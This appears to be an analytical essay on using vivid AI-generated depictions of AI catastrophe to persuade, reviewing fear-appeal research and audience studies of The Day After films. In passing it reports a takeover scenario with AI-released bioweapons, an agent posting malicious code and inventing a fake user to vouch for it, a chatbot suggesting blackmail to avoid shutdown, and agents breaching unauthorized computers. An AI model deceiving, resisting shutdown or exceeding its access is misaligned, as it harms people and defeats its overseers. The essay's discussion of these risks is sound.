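# Should vivid synthetic depictions of speculative AI catastrophe be used to persuade?

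## What these depictions are and how to judge their effects

A synthetic depiction is a picture or film of a constructed scene rather than a recording of a real event. The maker may draw it, stage it with actors, build it with computer graphics or, more recently, generate it with AI. Some synthetic depictions show a speculative catastrophe, a disaster that has not happened and whose probability experts dispute. A growing number show catastrophes caused by AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes groups that pay or train video creators to warn the public about AI. It also quotes Drew Spartz, a YouTuber with more than 300,000 subscribers who has moved from industry news to narrative videos, including some about ways a superhuman AI could take over the world. Supporters of such films hope to make a neglected danger feel real to the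 public, while critics think the films present frightening fiction as a forecast.

*AI 2027*, a forecast the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an ending in which an AI "releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities". The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the passage at the start of a long essay against such forecasts (Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). The weapons infect almost everyone without symptoms until a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few who are left. Suppose a campaigner turns this ending into a twenty-second clip that looks like drone footage from the evening news. The camera moves down a wide avenue at dawn, past abandoned cars with their doors open and a traffic light still changing. What would a viewer learn from this clip?

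A viewer of a twenty-second clip of an AI catastrophe may come to believe that such an event is possible, that it is likely, or that it would happen in the way shown. These are separate beliefs, and the clip supports them unequally. It can at least make a viewer consider an event they had never thought of, but film can show impossible events just as easily, and only biology and computer science can settle whether an AI could cause this one. The clip provides no evidence about likelihood, because a film-maker who put the odds at one in three could use the same footage as one who put them at one in a million.

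The clip is most specific about how the catastrophe happens, and this is also where it is most likely to be wrong, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable. If the chance of any AI catastrophe is 20%, a figure invented for illustration, and a quarter of that chance comes from engineered diseases, then the chance of a catastrophe by disease is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. If half of those cases involve a silent infection and a later trigger, the scenario in the clip has a 2.5% chance. A viewer who accepts the 20% figure but assumes that any catastrophe would look like the clip overestimates the chance of that scenario by a factor of eight.

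People who follow the subject do treat these beliefs as separate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, presumes that machines will eventually be superintelligent (better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks). Yet in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complains that he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human being. His doubt is about the mechanism, which a depiction of an empty avenue does not explain.

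### Four ways of making the scene

Drawn animation looks drawn, so viewers don't mistake it for a record of real events. Staged drama uses a real camera to film real actors in a real street, but the event is invented. In computer graphics, artists build a model of the street and software calculates how light would fall on it. In AI-generated footage, a system trained on many existing videos produces new frames from a written description, without a street or a model of one. Staged drama, computer graphics and AI-generated footage can all be photorealistic, meaning they look like camera footage, and film-makers often combine them in one shot.

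Generated footage differs from other depictions mainly in cost. To film a staged drama on an empty avenue, a producer needs permits, a crew and an early-morning start. To build the same scene in computer graphics, a studio has to pay specialists. Generative tools charge by the second, so a dead city costs the same as any other subject. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes 15-second clips at $0.07 a second, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). At that rate, one clip costs $1.05 and a minute of film, made from four clips, costs $4.20. The user can then ask in ordinary language for different lighting or a different position for the subject. In China, the company behind the Vidu model set an opening price from 0.09 yuan a second, just over one US cent, as the technology outlet 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* reported in October 2026; the rival Kling 4.0 produces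 30 seconds at a time. Sound is now standard, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

These prices leave out the script, the editing and failed attempts. Even so, one person can now make in an afternoon a photorealistic depiction of a catastrophe that used to require a studio or broadcaster, with its lawyers and editors. That person can also make ten versions and keep whichever frightens a test audience most.

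### Why people disagree about the danger

No AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind. There have been smaller incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into computers they weren't authorized to access. People disagree about what these incidents and the speed of AI progress imply.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, argued in Toronto in November 2026 that there is reason to worry about AI even if it isn't malicious. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports their reasoning. Making a system more intelligent does not bring its goals closer to what humans want. Training rewards a system for a high score, which it can earn without pursuing the goal its makers had in mind. People can catch the difference while they still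 understand what the system is doing. Hinton compared the situation after that to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Christiano's example was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public site and then invented a second user to vouch for it.

Christiano, who has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in the lectures that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives the shorter-term estimate. By takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them, any more than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in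 the process. Takeover in this sense is broader than the emptied avenue shown in the clip, so a campaigner who put "coin flip" over the clip would be misusing the figure.

Anthropic has raised the same worry as campaigners. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors in its share-sale papers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

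Doubters dispute different steps in the argument. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents in the recent incidents did what people had asked of them, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, the incidents show bad engineering, which better engineering can fix. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun also said in Seoul that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will appear overnight, and that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity. The point about gradual progress is stronger, because arguments from what AI cannot do at present go out of date quickly. LeCun already makes exceptions for mathematics and software.

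Michael I. Jordan, a founder of modern machine learning, rejects every step of Hinton's account of how we would reach superintelligence: that we know how the brain works, that we can copy it in silicon, and that many copies pooling what they learn would produce runaway growth. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he calls the whole subject science fiction, harmless as a side topic but "very, very harmful" as the dominant one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a milder view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change, which leaves time to build defences.

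Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander debated these scenarios in public letters. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and has put the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". One of his reasons is that intelligence is not a general power that a system has more or less of. He argues that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that the same trend has since produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and that nobody has given a reason why it should stop just short of human level. The record of the past few years favours Alexander on that point. Pinker's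 point about experiment still matters for the pathogen scenario, because someone or something has to make and test the pathogen in a laboratory, and ability in mathematics does not remove that step.

Counting experts doesn't settle the matter, because the counts concern different questions. A 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, cited in Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), found that over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The Philadelphia Inquirer writes that most experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to the species. Both can be true, so a film-maker can claim expert support by citing either one.

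### What to measure

Seven outcomes cover most of the effects that campaigners hope for and critics fear from a film. Judging a film by these outcomes is more precise than asking whether it worked.

| Outcome | What a researcher can ask or count |
|---|---|
| Attention | Views, minutes watched, what people remember a week later |
| Fear | How frightened or worried viewers report feeling |
| Judged probability | The percentage viewers give for a stated event by a stated date |
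| Understanding of the mechanism | Whether viewers can explain what would have to go wrong, and in what order |
| Support for a policy | Agreement with a named measure, such as a limit on training larger models |
| Action | Letters, donations, votes, changed habits |
| Trust in the sender | Whether viewers would believe the next message from the same source |

The attention a video gets often doesn't match how well viewers understand its subject. Spartz told the creators' meeting about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. It succeeded in getting attention, but the view count doesn't show whether viewers understood the experiment any better.

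Fear is neither a good nor a bad result in itself, because it can lead to action or to fatalism, the belief that the outcome is settled and action is pointless. Which of these follows depends largely on efficacy, the belief that a remedy works and that one can carry it out.

Campaigners tend to pay too little attention to trust, given that AI companies are among those warning about AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that an extinction warning also advertises a very powerful product, whether or not the speaker intends it. Alexander answers that academics with no company ties are just as worried. That is a fair defence of the warners' sincerity, but viewers who suspect a sales pitch may still discount the film and later ones like it.

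### A success that misinforms

Vividness is how concrete, detailed and emotionally striking a presentation is, regardless of the evidence it contains. Calibration is the match between how likely people think something is and how likely the evidence makes it.

Suppose a viewer gives some AI catastrophe a 5% chance when the evidence supports 20%. After watching a clip, the viewer says 60% and backs a policy that had seemed excessive. The clip has persuaded the viewer but made their estimate less accurate, since it was 15 points too low and is now 40 points too high. Under a standard way of scoring forecasts, which squares the error so that large errors count for more, the penalty rises from 0.15² = 0.0225 to 0.40² = 0.16, about seven times as much. A clip that moved the viewer to 25% would have both persuaded and informed them.

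The same example shows how strong the evidence would have to be to justify the viewer's response. Moving from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 60% (3 to 2) would require evidence 28.5 times more likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Moving from 5% to 20% would require a ratio of 4.75. An invented clip has a ratio of about 1, because anyone can generate one for a dollar whether or not the catastrophe is coming.

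Nobody can establish the correct probability of an AI catastrophe. Alexander would put it at 20% or higher, while LeCun told Forlini he was not worried "at all". An experiment can therefore show that a film raised people's estimates without showing whether it made them more accurate. Researchers can still test related beliefs that can be verified, such as what range of estimates experts give or whether anything of the kind has already happened.

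### The main case on each side

People neglect what they cannot picture, and defenders of vivid depiction base their case on this. An abstract risk expressed as a percentage gets less attention than a gas bill. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic's security team and founded a research group on AI risk, told the creators in Berkeley that the field's vocabulary means nothing to outsiders, whereas "I think we might all die" starts a conversation. Wells, a political journalist, had been reading about the danger for some time before the Toronto lectures "made it feel more real and urgent". If the public initially puts the risk at 5% and ought to put it at 20%, choosing to leave the danger abstract also has consequences, because people's estimates stay too low.

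The objection to this is that a picture makes a claim more persuasive without adding evidence for it. It pushes viewers who were too calm and viewers who were already too frightened in the same direction, and nothing about it ensures that either group ends up with an accurate estimate of the risk. It may also work through a cognitive bias, since imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Photorealism adds to the concern because people have good reason to treat footage as a record of real events, which raises a question of honesty separate from any effect on beliefs.

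Defenders can reply that a film need not show the picture alone. It can also show Christiano giving the coin-flip estimate, the definition of takeover and the reasons for both, so that viewers have an expert's testimony to weigh. That testimony would be equally good evidence over a black screen. The picture may keep more people watching long enough to hear it, but they may remember only the picture.

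## Fear appeals in health and climate campaigns

Health campaigners have tried for decades to work out when fear leads to action and when it leads to fatalism. Their pictures of diseased lungs, rotten teeth and wrecked cars are fear appeals, messages that try to change belief or conduct by showing a threat. A film of an AI catastrophe that ends with a call for a law is also a fear appeal. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they are ineffective.

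### Two judgements by the viewer

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, published an influential account of how fear appeals succeed and fail, *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, in 1992. Earlier theories could explain why a more frightening message often persuaded more people, but not why it sometimes backfired. In Witte's account, the extended parallel process model, the viewer makes two judgements, one after the other. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains them step by step.

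The viewer first judges how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor or unlikely to affect them, they stop there and do nothing, however good the remedy. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer. In 1988 US authorities urged 80 million households to test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they assumed their own homes had less radon than average and underestimated the harm it does.

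A viewer who feels threatened becomes afraid and then considers two things that Witte calls response efficacy, whether the remedy would work, and self-efficacy, whether the viewer could carry it out. If the message doesn't address either, viewers rely on what they already believe.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) quotes two messages about HIV written by the researchers Smerecnik and Ruiter. One tells readers that they can prevent infection by using a condom. A frightened reader who believes this can act on the danger, and may buy condoms or raise the subject with a partner. Witte calls this response danger control.

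The other version warns that people can become infected even while using a condom. Its reader may be just as frightened but has lost confidence in the remedy. The reader is left to manage the fear, a response Witte calls fear control. The reader may deny the risk ("it won't happen to me"), avoid the subject, or turn on the people who sent the message. Anger and counter-arguing in someone who feels pushed are called reactance. These reactions make the reader feel better but leave the danger as it was. A person who denies the risk of HIV, for example, does not ask a partner to use a condom.

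Witte also proposed a critical point, at which the felt threat begins to outweigh confidence in the remedy. For example, if a viewer's confidence is 5 on an invented ten-point scale, raising the felt threat from 2 to 4 makes the viewer more willing to act. At 6 the threat exceeds that confidence, and the viewer tries to control the fear instead of the danger. If Witte is right, a more frightening film can fail to persuade people whom a milder one would have persuaded, unless it also raises their confidence.

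### What the pooled experiments found

Experiments in this field are often small, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses, which average many results and give more weight to the precise ones. The usual measure is d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If d is 0.29, about 61 in 100 people who saw the frightening message score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 in 100 if the message had no effect.

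Witte and Mike Allen pooled more than a hundred articles in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) and found that stronger fear appeals moved people slightly in the intended direction. A shortened French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), gives the correlations as 0.14 for attitudes, 0.11 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour (equivalent to a d of about 0.3). Stronger appeals also increased defensive reactions, with a slightly higher correlation of 0.20, so the same message produced both danger control and fear control.

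Messages that combined strong fear with high efficacy persuaded best, as Witte had predicted. Contrary to Witte's model, however, a strong threat also persuaded more than a weak one among people who got a low-efficacy message. The model predicted that it would drive them into denial. Allen and Witte also found no significant interaction between threat and efficacy, so there was no clear sign that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. They suggest that they had too few studies to detect an interaction.

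*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a larger analysis, covering 248 separate samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not. It was also 0.43 when the message asked for a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 when it asked for a repeated one.

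Research on how frightening a message should be offers little support for using shocking pictures. Across 21 samples that compared a very frightening message with a moderately frightening one, the average difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so modest harm and modest benefit are both possible. Pictures and videos had a smaller average effect (0.20) than text (0.36). This does not prove that pictures persuade less, because the intervals overlap and the pictures and text mostly came from different studies on different subjects. Allen and Witte had found that messages about severity had a larger effect on how severe people thought a threat was than any other message element had on the belief it targeted, and they credited the vivid, often terrifying images. A picture can apparently make a threat look worse without making people more likely to follow the advice.

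Tannenbaum and colleagues also list their experiments individually. In some, researchers wrote two versions of a campaign, one of which gave people more confidence in the remedy. The table shows the effect of adding fear to each version in a selection of these experiments, including some that count against Witte's model.

| Recommended action | Effect of fear, weak or no efficacy message | Effect of fear, strong efficacy message | People in each comparison |
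|---|---|---|---|
| Using condoms against HIV | −0.19 | 0.76 | 30 and 30 |
| Seeking help for bulimia | −0.60 | 1.40 | 22 and 22 |
| Giving up smoking | −0.01 | 0.81 | 277 and 278 |
| Examining one's breasts for cancer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 55 and 55 |
| Getting a tetanus vaccine | 0.59 | 0.52 | 45 and 47 |
| Taking up exercise | 1.42 | 1.22 | 40 and 40 |

The smoking experiment deserves the most weight because of its size. Fear had a large effect on smokers who read a strong efficacy message but no effect on those who read a weak one. The results for vaccination and exercise do not fit this pattern, perhaps because most people already believe that vaccines and exercise are good for them and don't need an efficacy message.

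### The objection, and how far the reply goes

Most fear-appeal experiments do not vary threat and efficacy separately. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) argue in *Threatening communication* that these experiments therefore cannot test a theory about how the two combine. A proper test needs four groups, one for each combination of high or low threat with high or low efficacy. It should also measure behaviour, because people often do not act on their intentions. Only six studies met both conditions. In those six, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Peters and his co-authors conclude that campaigners should use threatening messages only after a pilot study has confirmed that the campaign raises efficacy.

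Their criticism of the method is reasonable. When Tannenbaum's team compares messages with and without an efficacy statement, it is mostly comparing different studies, with different topics and audiences. The team acknowledges that such comparisons are correlational. Still, six studies are a weak basis for advice to a whole profession.

Defenders of fear appeals reply that such appeals hardly ever backfire. Tannenbaum's team looked at many kinds of message, behaviour and audience and found none in which fear appeals did significant harm on average. Dolores Albarracín, one of the team, says in University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there are "no identifiable circumstances" in which they backfire. Peters and his co-authors don't report a backfire either. In their results, threat without efficacy fails to change behaviour, which wastes a campaign's money.

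The dispute resumed in 2018, when Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues argued that picture warnings on cigarette packs do not work. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) replied in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting* that recent evidence shows the warnings reduce smoking. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, Malouff (2018) says the critics rely mainly on knowing of no convincing experiment in which a fear appeal changed the behaviour of people with low self-efficacy. The lack of such experiments should make campaigners cautious, but it does not show that the warnings fail.

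Neither side has strong evidence about how fear appeals affect behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, covers 54 articles, most published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found the same vaccine uptake.

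### Which half of efficacy matters

In the most useful newer meta-analysis, Bigsby and Albarracín counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes, and separated response efficacy from self-efficacy. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, the average effect of a fear appeal was 0.31. This is close to the 2015 figure but does not independently confirm it, because Albarracín worked on both meta-analyses and the newer one includes more than half of the 2015 sample.

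Frightening messages had a clearly larger effect when they included a statement that the remedy works (0.35) than when they did not (0.18). Telling people that they could carry out the remedy made no clear difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). Bigsby and Albarracín then looked at 19 comparisons in which the experimenters had varied these two kinds of information. Adding only the information that the remedy works to a frightening message helped about as much as adding both kinds (0.73 and 0.81).

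This contradicts the critics' claim in *Sixty years of fear appeal research* that self-efficacy is especially important. Neither side can be confident, because Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study that varied the two beliefs independently, and they allow that the self-efficacy messages in their sample may have been weaker.

There is also little research on messages that reduce hope. Only 17 of the 158 comparisons tested messages saying that the remedy did not work, and only 10 tested messages saying that it was hard to carry out. Researchers probably avoid such experiments because they consider it unethical to lower people's confidence that they can protect themselves. The finding that fear appeals rarely backfire therefore rests mostly on messages that either offered a remedy or didn't mention one. A smoker who sees a message that doesn't mention a remedy still knows that quitting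 helps.

### Climate pictures and the feeling that it is too late

Climate change is a closer match for AI catastrophe than smoking is, because nobody can prevent it alone. *Fear Won't Do It* (Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, 2009) combines two studies, one of how people respond to pictures of climate change and one of how they respond to its icons, such as polar bears. Frightening images caught people's attention and made the problem feel important, but also tended to leave them feeling unable to do anything about it. People engaged more readily with unthreatening images that connected with their daily lives.

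O'Neill and other colleagues followed this up in 2013 with workshops in Australia, Britain and the United States, where participants sorted pictures by how important they made climate change feel and by how able to act they made people feel. Participants ranked pictures of climate impacts high on importance but low on ability to act, and ranked pictures of cleaner energy high on ability to act.

This work cannot prove that fear paralyses people, although campaigners often cite it as proof. Participants sorted pictures by comparing them with one another, and they would be expected to rank a solar panel above a flood on ability to act because the solar panel shows something to do. To show that the flood picture makes people more helpless than they were before, a researcher would have to measure the same people beforehand or compare them with a group who saw no picture. Participants also reported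 their feelings in a workshop, which may not predict what they do at home.

The meta-analyses include a few relevant experiments, with mixed results. Tannenbaum's team put the average effect of fear appeals on environmental and social topics at 0.24, from 13 samples. Bigsby and Albarracín, who left out attitudes, found an average effect of 0.06 from 11 comparisons, among the weakest of any topic. With an effect of 0.06, 52 in 100 people who saw the frightening message would score above the average of those who did not. A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that fear changes people's attitudes toward the environment more than their behavior.

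The quality of the argument may matter too. Tannenbaum's list includes Dutch experiments by Anneloes Meijnders and colleagues, who frightened people about carbon dioxide emissions and then gave them strong or weak arguments for saving energy. In one experiment, fear moved people towards the advice when the arguments were strong (0.47) and away from it when they were weak (−0.27). In another, fear helped about equally with strong and weak arguments. Each comparison had only 40 or 54 people, so chance may explain the difference.

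In a much larger trial, published in 2024 as *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues gave 59,440 people in 63 countries one of eleven short interventions or none. One intervention was a bleak account of climate science, written to arouse negative emotions. It raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. The researchers also offered participants a tedious on-screen task that paid for planting real trees. No intervention increased how much of the task people did, and several reduced it.

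The bleak text therefore gained an audience but did not get readers to make more effort, at least in a single session. The trial did not measure whether readers came to think it was too late, so it leaves open whether doom messages cause resignation. The climate evidence supports the more modest worry that frightening pictures get people to pay attention and share them but have little or no effect on harder forms of action.

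### From the smoker to the citizen

A smoker who fears cancer can stop smoking, but a citizen who fears superintelligence can only write a letter, vote or join a march, and these actions protect nobody unless many others do the same. Perceived efficacy therefore depends on whether the citizen believes that enough people will join in, that the government will respond, and that its response will hold back the laboratories, including those abroad. Someone who gives each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, thinks the remedy has a one in eight chance of working.

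In health campaigns, telling people that they could carry out the recommended action (self-efficacy) had no measurable added effect, while evidence that the action works (response efficacy) helped. Campaigners can easily include the first in an AI film, for example by saying that signing a petition takes a minute. Response efficacy is harder to supply for AI. A call to action at the end of an advertisement supplies it only if viewers believe that the action will make a difference.

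Witte's discussion of nuclear power shows another difficulty. Witte places reactor accidents among the hazards that people dread and feel unable to control. People who live next to a reactor may ignore it, play down the danger or protest angrily, and Witte counts all three as fear control. This classification is odd for a political campaign, because protest is often what campaigners want, and enough of it can close a reactor. Researchers studying AI films would have to count protest as action and separately measure whether viewers think the outcome is already settled.

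Witte also cites a French poll that suggests what frightened people want from such a message. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities reassured people that their own reactors were safe. Among people living near two French nuclear sites, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and another 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radioactivity.

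Several of the health findings become weaker when the remedy is collective:

- The average effects of 0.29 and 0.31 come mostly from health advice that protects the person who follows it, so they are probably too high for AI.
- The advantage of one-time actions may shrink. A vaccination protects the patient that day, while a vote is also a single act but may change nothing.
- The reassurance about backfire is the least secure. A health message that leaves out the remedy can rely on what people already know. Few viewers of an AI film have a remedy in mind that they trust.

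The warning from Peters and colleagues gains force for the same reason, and their suggested pilot study would cost an AI campaign very little.

An early test of AI messages is consistent with this but does not prove it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, and those about jobs and children the most. They explain this partly by people's tendency to avoid reminders of death. The health evidence gives that explanation only limited support. When experimenters measured the effect on the same day, fear appeals that mentioned death had a smaller average effect (0.16) than those that did not (0.34), but the intervals overlap slightly and both effects were positive. People may also prefer messages about jobs and children because they can imagine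 a school or an employer taking action.

Health researchers also assume that the threat is real. Nobody seriously disputes that smoking causes cancer, so they can safely call a smoker's disbelief denial. But experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a viewer who rejects a film depicting one may be defending against fear or may have weighed the claim and found it weak. Researchers can't distinguish the two with a questionnaire that records only disbelief.

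Accepting a warning isn't a reliable sign of good judgement either. Smart and Fejer tested fear appeals about drugs in a 1974 experiment that Tannenbaum's team included in their meta-analysis. Warnings about marijuana had almost no effect on people who did not use it (−0.05) and slightly backfired among those who did (−0.17). Warnings about a fictitious drug had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest in the meta-analysis. It is easy to avoid a drug that nobody has offered you, which must explain some of the difference. But the audience also had no experience to check the warning against, and nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe either.

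## The Day After and The Day After Tomorrow: disaster films whose audiences were surveyed

*The Day After* and *The Day After Tomorrow* resemble a film about AI catastrophe more closely than any health leaflet does. Each was a realistic, feature-length depiction of a disaster that had not happened. Each drew tens of millions of viewers, and researchers questioned people both beforehand and afterwards.

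The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on November 20, 1983. It follows a surgeon, a farming family preparing for a wedding, an airman from a missile silo, and others around Kansas City through a nuclear war. By the end, most of them are dead or dying. About 100 million people watched, more than had watched any earlier television film, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's public reception.

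### A quarrel over a film few had seen

The makers called the film apolitical. GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) recounts that the Defense Department offered to help with the production only if the script made clear that the Soviets had caused the attack, and that the makers refused. They also cut a reference to the American missiles then bound for West Germany. But the screenwriter had worked largely from disarmament literature, and the director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". Officials in Reagan's administration had been telling the public that a nuclear war was survivable, and one had recommended sheltering in a hole covered with doors and dirt.

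Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to building more nuclear weapons, treated the broadcast of *The Day After* as free advertising. They organised viewing parties, sent out discussion kits and set up local telephone numbers so that frightened viewers had somewhere to turn the next day. The film itself offered no remedy. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that it would leave people hopeless and did not address how to prevent a nuclear war. Health researchers raise the same objection about efficacy, although Gergen's own answer was deterrence, the policy of keeping enough weapons that nobody dares to attack.

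ABC followed the film with a live 90-minute discussion. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared first. He agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said American policy had been based on this view for decades. A panel then argued about the film. Its members included Henry Kissinger, who called the film simple-minded, and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had warned that even a small nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". Members of the studio audience asked calm, well-informed questions. They weren't typical viewers, but the panic that commentators had predicted didn't appear elsewhere either. Some viewers were badly upset, but the hotlines for distressed viewers got few calls.

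### Feelings changed more than policy views

Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll that found the same support for a nuclear freeze after the broadcast as before. Another poll, reported in *Time*, found more support for Reagan's nuclear policies and less expectation of war among people who had watched. One reason may be that as many as eight in ten Americans already backed a freeze by 1982, which left few to convert. Another may be that viewers could attach to the film whatever remedy they already believed in. In a television programme that followed two politically active families, the family that favoured deterrence dismissed the film as propaganda, while the one that favoured disarmament thought it would wake people up.

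Pollsters who ask only about policy can miss a film's other effects. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. Respondents now thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and had less wish to survive it. They also felt less able to help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

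That combination fits poorly with Witte's model of fear appeals, in which frightened people who lack confidence in the remedy turn to denial. People may be willing to join a protest they don't expect to succeed. But Schofield and Pavelchak measured only intentions, so people who said they would join may not actually do so.

Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity, which is plausible after weeks of magazine covers and argument. But other news, including the dispute over the new missiles in Europe, would also have reached both groups. The survey is therefore better evidence about the whole episode than about the film itself.

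### What the film did to Reagan

Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) makes a larger claim about one viewer, President Reagan. It counts the film among the events of autumn 1983 that led to a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. The best evidence is his diary entry for October 10, reprinted in his memoirs. Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David that day and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". Because he wrote the entry on the day he saw the film, it is good evidence of an emotional effect.

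The entry is weaker evidence of a change in policy. Reagan goes on to write that a deterrent is needed so that there is never a nuclear war, and deterrence was already the policy. Overpeck adds that Reagan came away convinced that nobody could win such a war, and that he ordered faster research on a missile shield when he learned that some people in both armed forces thought otherwise. But Reagan had announced the shield in March, months before he saw the film. He also kept insisting on the missiles in Europe, and arms talks did not resume for more than a year. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy.

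Even Military History Now describes Reagan as someone who was already a nuclear abolitionist, though his staff kept this quiet. In September a Soviet warning system had mistakenly reported incoming American missiles, and in November Soviet forces went on alert over a NATO exercise. These events and the film pushed Reagan in the same direction within a few weeks, so nobody can isolate the film's effect. It probably strengthened a conviction he already held.

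### An ice age in three countries

Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* opened at the end of May 2004. In the film, global warming shuts down the ocean current that warms the North Atlantic. A wave floods Manhattan, storms freeze people where they stand, and a new ice age begins almost at once. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) estimates that 70 to 100 million people had seen the film by mid-September.

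Three teams studied audiences of *The Day After Tomorrow*. In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz conducted two national surveys, one a week before the release and one four weeks later, with extra film-goers in the second. He reported them in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues handed out questionnaires at a cinema in Norwich, England. Reusswig's team did the same in six German cities. The American figures in the table come from Leiserowitz's essay *The Day After Tomorrow*.

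| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | People who saw the film with people who didn't | The same 301 people before and after | The same 1,118 people before and after |
| Time of the answers compared | Weeks after the release | On the way in and on the way out | On the way in and on the way out |
| Worry | 83% of viewers concerned about global warming, 72% of others | Average concern rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | No change in fear |
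| Likelihood | Viewers more convinced that climate change was real | Judged chance of experiencing it in one's lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an 8-point scale | Share calling climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7% |

Leiserowitz concluded that a story film can change minds "at scale. Period." But the European teams found that audiences thought climate change less likely after seeing the film. In Britain, judged likelihood fell slightly (by about 0.14 on the d scale used for the health experiments), while concern rose slightly (by about 0.23). The fall in judged likelihood was larger in Germany. Of the 461 people there who had called climate change "very probable", 230 moved down to "rather probable", while only 63 people moved the other way. Random variation between the two questionnaires doesn't explain this difference, because it would have moved about as many people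 up as down.

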